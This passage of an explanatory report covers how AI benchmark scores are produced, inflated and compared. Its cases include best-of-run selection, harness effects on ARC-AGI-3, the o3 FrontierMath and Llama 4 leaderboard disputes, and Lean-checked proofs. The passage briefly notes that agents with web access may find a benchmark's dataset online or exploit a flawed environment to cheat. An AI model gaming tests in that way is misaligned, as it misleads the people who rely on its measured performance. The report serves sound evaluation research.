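Testers running GPQA Diamond have little to decide beyond the prompt and the randomness setting, and Epoch AI says the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on such a simple test. The 0.2-point gap in the MiMo pair is consistent with this.

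Testing an agent, meaning a model that takes many steps with tools, involves far more choices. The tester chooses the machine the agent works on and the harness, which alone can change a score by more than 10 points. In some tests a second model plays the customer or grades the answer, and the choice of that model also affects the score. So can the programming interface that carries the messages. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common standard one on tau-bench, a benchmark with a simulated user.

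At each of these points, the developer can honestly get a higher score from its model than an outsider does, because it knows which harness suits the model and may have trained the model in that harness.

Outside testers also make mistakes, many of which lower the score. Servers time out or answers arrive cut off, and a tester may count the missing answers as wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that 8 of 48 problems ran into such errors when it tested Grok 4 in July 2025. The same page records a tenfold increase in the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that each model could use, because more and more models were reaching the old limit. So some of the 5 points that SPAR calls over-reporting probably comes from outside testers scoring models too low, though nobody has worked out how much.

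In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (52%). This figure doesn't account for sampling noise or show which organisation's score was higher. Scores that come only from the developer are most common on agent tests (15.1%) and rare on safety tests (0.8%), so outside checks are often missing on agent tests, where the developer had the most freedom.

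An accurate score can still support a misleading comparison. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the safety researcher Lawrence Chan examined several launch announcements and concluded that specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct" but that the headlines often mislead. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, but the other models in the chart had not. Under the same conditions as the others, it scored 87.2%. The caption mentioned the method used for GPT-4o but didn't say that the other models were tested without it.

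### Reporting the best of several runs

A developer that publishes the best of five runs inflates its score. The model did achieve that score, but a sixth run would probably be lower.

If the results follow a bell curve, the expected value of the best of N runs is μ + c·σ, where μ is the true average, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and c depends only on N. For five runs c is 1.16, so a standard deviation of 2 points adds about 2.3 points. A model with a true average of 72% would then have an expected best score of about 74.3%.

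| Number of runs | c | Points added if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

Two points is a little more than the spread in real tests of this kind. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times per setup, and found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points. In one setup, Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and its best run reached 25.2%. The formula predicts that the best of ten runs will beat the average by 2.8 points, and it did so by 2.9. The model ran at temperature 0, which should in theory make it give the same answer every time, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences. In a long task, a small early difference can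 lead to a completely different solution.

Choosing the best attempt at each *task* raises a score much more than choosing the best run. In the same experiments, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single attempt. The figure is 52.9% if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, and 15.5% if all five must succeed. All three are legitimate measures, but mistaking the any-of-five score for the single-attempt score overstates the latter by 18.5 points.

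Choosing the best of several reruns can't explain much of the 5-point average that SPAR found, because with a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer would need about a hundred runs to gain that much. But developers also choose among prompts, harnesses and effort levels, and those choices can differ by more. If the scores of five settings had a standard deviation of 4 points, the best would be about 4.7 points above the average. Part of that advantage would be luck, and part would be real, because one setting may suit the model better and customers may be able to use it too. A developer can separate the two by running the winning setting once more and publishing the new score instead of the original.

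### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released. According to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in a livestream that every model on the market scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a math benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. With o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%", Chen said. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer.

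OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI published its own result of around 10% for the model. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives the publication date as 18 April.

Chance can't explain the difference. A score of 10% on 290 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points, and 25% on 180 problems has one of 3.2, so the two results are about four standard errors apart. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems (the 180 in an early version of the benchmark instead of the 290 in the later one). Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test and couldn't say which of these mattered.

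The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said the public o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version for speed and everyday use, so benchmark results might differ. The two scores would not form a pair under SPAR's rules because they belong to different models.

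Chen's statement may therefore have been true. BusinessGhana also reports that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower score that matched the outside one. A forecaster had reason to start from 25% when estimating what OpenAI could do in its laboratory at any price, but needed the lower figure to estimate what customers would be able to use. The livestream had emphasized the higher figure.

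Errors in the benchmark also make both numbers imperfect measures of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. In the main set, which the o3 results come from, the update corrected 123 problems and removed another 5. A model that solves a problem is normally marked wrong if the answer key has an error, so both old scores may be somewhat too low.

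### Meta's Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

The Llama 4 case, also from April 2025, concerned which model was tested more than the test settings. LMArena, then better known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. Meta advertised a high rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on the site was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation. This was not the version that the public could download.

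heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta labelled the model correctly and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, but that Meta gave no hint that the result didn't apply to the free version. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), a blog post on the affair, recounts that LMArena's operators publicly criticised Meta within days, saying that it should have made the customisation clearer, and announced changes to their rules.

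Meta's well-known denial concerned a different accusation, made in anonymous posts, that the company had trained Llama 4 on the test questions themselves. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true". Users had also complained that the model performed unevenly, and Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* quotes Al-Dahle blaming this on implementations that still needed to be stabilised.

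LeCun's admission comes from a Financial Times interview published in January 2026. Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying the results were "fudged a little bit" and adds that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can avoid training on the test questions and still enter whichever version does best on each test. LeCun was close to the events, but a separate unit was responsible for the Llama models. He was also leaving to start a new company after disagreements with Meta, so he wasn't a neutral source. His remark does fit what Meta had already conceded about LMArena.

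It also fits the pattern of private testing that Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) had found by then in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that LMArena let a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred, and they counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4. To see how much ratings could differ by chance, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

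Those ratings had margins of error of about 20 points each way, or a standard error of roughly 11. With 27 equally good versions and the same number of votes for each, the highest-rated would come out about 20 points above its true rating by luck. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so picking the highest-rated would also have found a model that voters really preferred. Singh and colleagues did not have the private ratings, so they could not say how much Meta gained.

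On GPQA Diamond, Meta's published score for Maverick, a model from the same family, was 2.8 points above the outside score. This was the largest positive gap of the eight, but only one standard error. An appealing style does little to raise a model's score on a multiple-choice science test, and Meta's own score there was about as reliable as other developers' scores.

### Changes in reporting since 2025

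Some developers now let outsiders help measure their models' performance. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* includes 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI carried out and Epoch AI graded. This arrangement lets the developer use its best setup but prevents it from grading the answers generously. The developer can still decide how many runs to make and which to hand over.

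Governments have also begun to run their own tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and its report lists CAISI's own tests and the developer's self-reported scores as separate sources. Developers' footnotes have also improved. Despite its revisions, the launch post for GPT-6 Astra included footnotes with the kind of detail missing from Meta's 2025 announcement.

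Most published scores still cannot be checked against a score from a second party. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one party.

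## Whether a score can be reproduced and compared

Most published scores have a single source, so a reader who doubts one has to rerun the test or compare the score with those of other models. To rerun the test, the reader needs a record of what the tester did. Scores for different models are comparable only if the testers worked under similar enough conditions for a gap to reflect a difference between the models.

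### The testing pipeline

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write a benchmark score as a chain of functions:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of questions, and P turns them into prompts. I is the procedure for getting answers from the model, m. E extracts and marks the answers, and A combines the marks into one number. Changing any part of this chain can change the score, even if the model stays the same. Epoch AI describes a similar chain, using GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, as its main example.

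The tester starts by choosing a prompt. GPQA Diamond needs only a template for the question and its four possible answers, but the testing programs that Epoch AI compared use different ones. The research group EleutherAI instructs the model to think step by step in its program, while OpenAI asks only for a letter in the one it published with its gpt-oss models. The default temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, also differs. It is 0 in EleutherAI's program, 1.0 in the gpt-oss one and 0.5 in two others.

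Such choices matter little on GPQA Diamond, but other settings can ruin a score if they conflict with how a model formats its answers. RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, ends a model's response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its reasoning, before it answers, so its responses came back blank. When Berriche and colleagues removed the rule, allowed longer responses and stripped out the reasoning before marking, the score rose by 85.9 points.

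On tests of agents, the harness matters most. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do. Testers who tune a harness to each model risk tuning it to the benchmark as well.

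An agent also needs an environment to work in, usually a virtual machine or a sealed-off container. Epoch AI considers the environment's effect moderate, unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat. Agents with web access are the hardest to contain. They may find the original dataset, or a site that has copied part of it, so testers have to keep adding to the list of blocked sites.

To grade multiple-choice questions, software has to find the chosen letter in a long response. For eight of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested, the score depended on the rule for finding the letter. The largest difference was 79.7 points, but the median was 1.3. Testers also have to decide what to do with responses that the software can't read. If a model answers 100 questions and the software can read 60 of the responses, 48 of which are correct, the score is 48% if the unreadable responses count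 as wrong and 80% if the tester leaves them out.

Finally, scores depend on how the tester reaches the model, usually through a programming interface. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and MiniMax's 23-point difference on tau-bench came from the same kind of change. Many companies host open-weight models, so the tester must also choose a host. Epoch AI tested several of these models on GPQA Diamond and found that every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts cut responses off or returned empty ones, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. OpenRouter, a reseller, did not pass the reasoning-effort setting to Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three levels.

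Epoch AI counted such failures as wrong answers in this experiment, although it normally reruns a test until none occur. Hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. An outside score for an open-weight model is therefore more likely to be too low in the week of release than a few months later.

Small effects can add up. Suppose the prompt, the environment and the host each shift a score by 3 points and the harness shifts it by 5. If the shifts are independent, their typical combined size is √(3² + 3² + 3² + 5²), or about 7 points. If they are all in the same direction, the total is 14 points.

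Large errors often affect a single model. Of the 15 kinds of fault that Berriche and colleagues found in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, four affected just one of the ten models each, with gaps of 40 to 86 points. When they retested all ten models in one standard setup, nine moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Each model had eight chances to move, though, so this is less dramatic than it sounds. The standard setup also relies on a language model as judge, and Berriche and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool, without claiming that its scores are correct. Still, a reader who sees an implausibly low score should suspect a fault in the setup before concluding that the model is weak.

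### One model in two harnesses

Of the leading models' headline scores, GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 is probably the one most affected by the harness. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI looked into why. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026),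 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The scores and costs (to the nearest $100) come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

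| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

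No single correction converts one column of scores into the other. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort seems to matter enormously in the standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter, so even a statement like "more reasoning helps" depends on the harness. (In the standard harness the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, which ARC Prize doesn't explain.)

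The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so a forecaster who wants to know how fast models are improving should use its scores. They rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a gain of 55 percentage points. Mixing scores from the two harnesses gives a gain of 92 points, which overstates the improvement by two-thirds. The adapter tests what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Its scores are the better starting point for forecasting what customers will be able to do with AI products, since OpenAI uses the same features in its own products.

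OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which test is fairer. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and argues that a harness that deletes it measures the harness rather than the model. ARC Prize replies that a future general AI should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this dispute, and its post ends by recommending its own interface to developers. But ARC Prize ran the adapter test itself and got the higher score, so the two disagree only about what the score means.

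Other developers' scores also depend on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness from Nvidia. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. A reader needs to know which harness produced Fable 5.2's score before concluding that the model is far ahead of Astra, which scored 62.7%. Scores this close to 100% are also weak evidence of which leading model is best.

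### How large a gap has to be

Even under identical conditions, two scores can differ by luck. If a model gets 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 points. The gap between two such models, tested separately, has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.0 points. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 × 4.0, or about 8 points. A 2-point gap would be significant only on a benchmark with at least about 3,100 questions.

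Comparing the models question by question can be much more precise than comparing their totals. Suppose that on a test of 198 questions, model A answers 164 correctly (83%) and model B answers 152 (77%). The gap of 6 points is too small to be significant if only the totals are known. But suppose both models are right on 146 questions and both are wrong on 28. The gap then comes entirely from the remaining 24, where A is right on 18 and B on the other 6. The standard error of the gap is now √(24 − 12² / 198) / 198, or 2.4 points. The gap is about two and a half times that, so it is significant.

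The same totals could also come from models that disagree on 60 questions, with A right on 36 and B on 24. The standard error would then be 3.9 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Readers need the individual answers to tell which case applies.

Running a test many times removes only part of the uncertainty in its score. Epoch AI says testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the scores. Averaging reduces random variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from which 198 questions the benchmark happens to contain. If a quarter of the variance comes from the model answering the same question differently from run to run, averaging 16 runs lowers the standard error only from 2.8 to 2.5 percentage points.

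### The Evaluation Cards audit

Testers could settle many of these doubts by publishing their settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues checked how often testers do this. They began by reviewing 52 papers on how to report AI tests and interviewing 12 people who run or use such tests. They then used software to gather results from testing programs, leaderboards and volunteers, and to match the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark. On 4 June 2026 the database covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations.

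Reuel and colleagues sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. For most tests, they looked only for the temperature and the maximum response length. For agent tests, they also looked for the harness and the evaluation plan and limits. Of all the combinations, 48,698, or 96.5%, lacked at least one required field. The maximum length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%, and every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits.

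This standard is lenient in not requiring the prompt, the random seed or the hardware, so a result could pass and still be impossible to rerun exactly. It is harsh in treating a field as missing when it is blank in the database, since the original report may include that information. The 96.5% therefore describes what a user of the database can find, and a reader of the original reports would probably find more.

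Reuel and colleagues found disagreements in 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%) from the same database. Each group holds several organisations' scores for one model on one metric, and the threshold for a disagreement is 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points for a percentage score. For example, GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 range from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. With 500 questions, that gap is more than eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

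The paper also gives a much lower disagreement rate, 7.2%, which uses a different denominator. Only 1.8% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, or about 900, have scores from more than one party, and 7.2% of 900 is about 65 pairs. But two parties can report on the same pair without giving comparable scores, for instance if they used different metrics. The 181 groups cover at most 181 of the 900 pairs, so more than 700 pairs have no comparable scores. Those pairs count as agreeing in the 7.2% figure and are left out of the 51.9% figure. The 65 pairs can contain 94 divergent groups because a pair with several metrics can contain several groups. The 51.9% figure is the relevant one for a reader who has found two scores for the same model on the same metric.

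But it probably overstates how often careful testers disagree. The threshold doesn't account for chance, which matters on small benchmarks. If a quarter of the variance comes from differences between runs, as in the example above, two testers who run the same model once each on the same 30 questions will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Matching errors also create false disagreements. In a manual check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software matched 98.3% of the model names correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmark names.

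As an example of a large gap, the paper lists Llama 3.2 at 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. This gap may be an error, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

### Public tests, private tests and hybrids

A score that anyone can reproduce may still lack validity, meaning that it may not reflect the ability that interests a forecaster. Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify the questions in four cybersecurity benchmarks, and the majority view was that more than 95% of the questions test the recall of facts. An outsider could reproduce scores on these benchmarks and learn little about whether a model can analyse an attack. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications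 on the weaknesses of benchmarks and lists doubtful validity among the recurring problems, along with leaked questions and developers gaming the results.

Leaks are the main drawback of public tests. Developers train models on much of the internet, so a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions and answers before the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early case in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* On the easiest problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two sets had been equally hard for the model, the chance of a split this extreme would have been about 1 in 90,000. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but memorisation is the more likely explanation. Rerunning the older problems would have reproduced the perfect score without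 revealing any memorisation.

Keeping the questions private makes leaks less likely. ARC Prize, for instance, reports top scores only on unpublished sets of tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). But a tester who uses a commercial model has to send every question to the company's servers, where the company could log it. Testers can avoid the developer's servers by using another host for an open-weight model, but then they risk the faults that Epoch AI found.

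Private tests also require trust in whoever runs them. Scale AI uses unpublished questions to rank models on its SEAL leaderboards, and it also sells training data to AI developers. Its clients' models could do well because the training data resembles the test, even if nobody at Scale AI intends that. Outsiders can't check for this without seeing the questions.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. Testers would regularly replace the private content, which includes the questions, answers and scoring thresholds. The public design would cover what the test should measure, how it works and the evidence that it is valid. The proposal is modeled on the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST,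 the US standards agency, tests face recognition in a similar way, using hidden data and publishing its protocols and reports.

Part of their argument comes from economic models of incentives. In one, an examiner measures several skills but doesn't reveal how much each will count, so the person being examined has to spread their effort over all of them. Under some conditions, this works better than any fully open scheme, but openness can be better if developers respond to a known test by really improving their models.

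Supporters of full openness object that hiding any part of a test favors insiders, and they would deal with leaks by constantly adding questions. Others would keep the test's design secret too, because any information helps developers game the test.

The hybrid seems the best of these options for forecasting, but a public design doesn't show that the testers followed it or that their answer key is right. FrontierMath has a public design and mostly private problems, and its June 2026 update still had to address errors in 42% of the problems. Publishing retired questions would let outsiders check the old answer keys, and would do little harm because the questions are no longer in use. Few AI benchmarks have anything like the studies comparing SAT scores with college grades. One of the closest equivalents is METR's experiment with project maintainers, which found a 24-point gap between passing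 tests and earning the maintainers' approval.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Readers hardly need to trust the source of a computer-checked proof, because they can check the result themselves. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on the social network X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* uses the post's wording as its headline. The post was a weak source because it was brief and came from an employee of the company whose model, Claude Fable, had helped to find the result.

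Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was easy to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, states the conjecture as the claim that any such map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a non-zero constant. Alpöge gave a map in three variables that meets this condition but has no polynomial inverse. A reader can check that the determinant is a non-zero constant, then look for two points that the map sends to the same place, which rules out an inverse.

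Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives the map and short code to check it. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement.

The Riemann hypothesis took far more checking. It is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge released a proof found with Claude on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the release consisted of a four-page note and source code for the proof assistant Lean, with no paper. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes out every step of a proof, and a program called the kernel checks each one.

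The next day, the Lean community certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four requirements:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
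3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) posted a table of checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. One independently written kernel, nanoda, checked the whole proof in less than half an hour. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks on other computers and published the scripts.

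Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, but the verdicts came from the kernels. Anyone who sees a possible conflict of interest in using an Anthropic product can run the kernels without Claude.

Kernels can have bugs too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) cites two reports on bugs in Lean's kernel from August 2026 and says that AI agents are very good at finding such flaws. Lean now includes four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent, although a compiler fault could still cause an error. A mistake in the Riemann proof could have gone undetected only if every kernel that checked the proof failed to catch it.

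Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how strong this evidence is. Almost all announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis are wrong, so a reader might have initially given this one a 1% chance of being right. Suppose, pessimistically, that the checks would pass one wrong proof in 10,000. Passing them then raises the odds that the proof is right from 1:99 to about 100:1, or 99%, regardless of who announced it.

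"Checked in Lean" is much weaker evidence when nobody has gone through the four requirements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, around 45% of which came with Lean code. According to a passage of the post that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so readers who assumed that the main theorem had been checked would be responsible for that mistake.

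A checked proof is also weaker evidence about AI than about mathematics. The Riemann proof shows that an expert working with Claude could find it by November 2026. It doesn't show how much of the work the expert did, or how often the same model would succeed on other open problems. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can produce the same proof as one that succeeds every time. In mathematics, software can check exactly whether a model's answer is right, which it can't do for most office work. A proof can also be correct without people understanding it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it adopted without a full proof.

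The checks also don't show what a proof cost. A proof would pass whether it took one computer an afternoon or thousands of computers several months. To predict when such results will become cheap, forecasters need records like those First Proof published for its ten problems, which include the costs and logs of every system, including those that failed.

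## Databases, leaderboards and combined indices

Someone comparing twenty models is more likely to use an aggregator than to open twenty system cards. People use the word "aggregator" for four quite different things.

| Kind of aggregator | Example | What it adds | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that copies developers' scores | LLM Stats | Wide coverage | Passes on developers' mistakes and bias |
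| Organisation that reruns tests | Artificial Analysis | One set of conditions for all models | One flaw in the setup affects every score |
| Mixed database | Epoch AI's benchmarking hub | A source label on each score | Readers ignore the labels |
| Leaderboard based on votes | LMArena | Questions and judgments from real users | Popularity passes for ability |

A site that copies scores also copies any errors in them. One that copied OpenAI's table on the evening of GPT-6 Astra's launch would have kept that evening's temporary errors until someone rechecked it.

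LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* compares developers' coding scores with "hard evidence", which combines verified results, community tests and votes from the site's own coding arena. For the 49 models with enough of both, the correlation is 0.79. But the site standardises each set of scores first, so the correlation shows only that the two sets rank models similarly. If every developer inflated its scores by ten points, the correlation would still be 0.79. Some of the finer breakdowns mean very little. For one benchmark, the reported correlation of −0.53 is based on three models.

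Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it retries a failed request up to 30 times and doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. This should prevent many of the artificially low scores that outside testers can produce. However, it uses AI models for much of the grading, and changing the grader can change every model's score. Scores rose slightly when it upgraded its graders in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

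Epoch AI's benchmarking hub combines results from its own tests with results from other sources. Since the overhaul described in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch AI has stored the prompt, answer and score for each question in its own runs. It mostly relies on benchmarks' creators to check outside results. Benchmarks labelled "external" aren't necessarily independent of AI developers, since one of them, GDPval, belongs to OpenAI.

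Epoch AI has also begun to review the benchmarks themselves. Mantell and Stewart report that in an October 2026 batch of eight, Epoch AI graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Leaderboards based on votes

LMArena turns its visitors' votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected share of votes for model 1 is 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)). Voters prefer a model with a 20-point lead 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead 64% of the time. They bring their own questions, which a fixed benchmark can't offer. But they vote for answers they like, and may not notice that a confident, well-formatted answer is wrong.

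Besides criticizing private testing on LMArena, Singh and colleagues estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that LMArena had quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters, although its official list of retired models had only 47.

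LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that developers who submitted more versions had simply chosen to test more, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. It also said the paper had undercounted open models by leaving out families such as Llama and Gemma, and that gains on ArenaHard were not gains on the arena itself. It objected to a simulation that treated the private versions as equally good, since a developer who picks the best of several different models does end up with a better one.

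The last objection is correct but incomplete, because part of the gain is still luck, as the different ratings of two identical models showed. LMArena can remove that luck by computing the public rating only from votes cast after release. It had already tightened its rules after the Llama 4 affair, and it now said it would change how it chose models for each contest to spread votes more evenly, but it kept private testing.

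In 2025 Polymarket, a prediction exchange, ran monthly markets on which company had the best AI model and settled them by the top score on LMArena's text leaderboard at a set time. The rules specified whether to apply LMArena's correction for length and formatting, because the correction could change the winner. Kalshi, another exchange, used the same leaderboard for its markets on the top model. Prices in these markets forecast how people will have voted by a particular day, so they can favor a company whose model is expected to appeal to voters even if it is otherwise ordinary.

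Other scoreboards may also rank models differently from the voters. Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a vendor's comparison, found the two models tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis' index. LMArena's agent leaderboard ranked Fable 5.1 first, with overlapping error bars, and Epoch AI's index put Astra ahead.

### Two ways to compute an index

Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the category scores for Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, which matches the official total of 26.0 apart from rounding. Without the science category, the model would score 30.4. The weights express someone's view of what matters, so neither total is more correct.

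Changing an index's tests can move its scores more than a new model does. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, down from 73 on the previous version. Rankings can change too. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) criticises other comparisons for using an outdated version of the index, on which Fable 5.1 won by 66 to 61, when the two models were tied at 53 on the current version. A forecaster who compares scores across versions without noticing the change could conclude that AI had got worse.

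The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids hand-set weights. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

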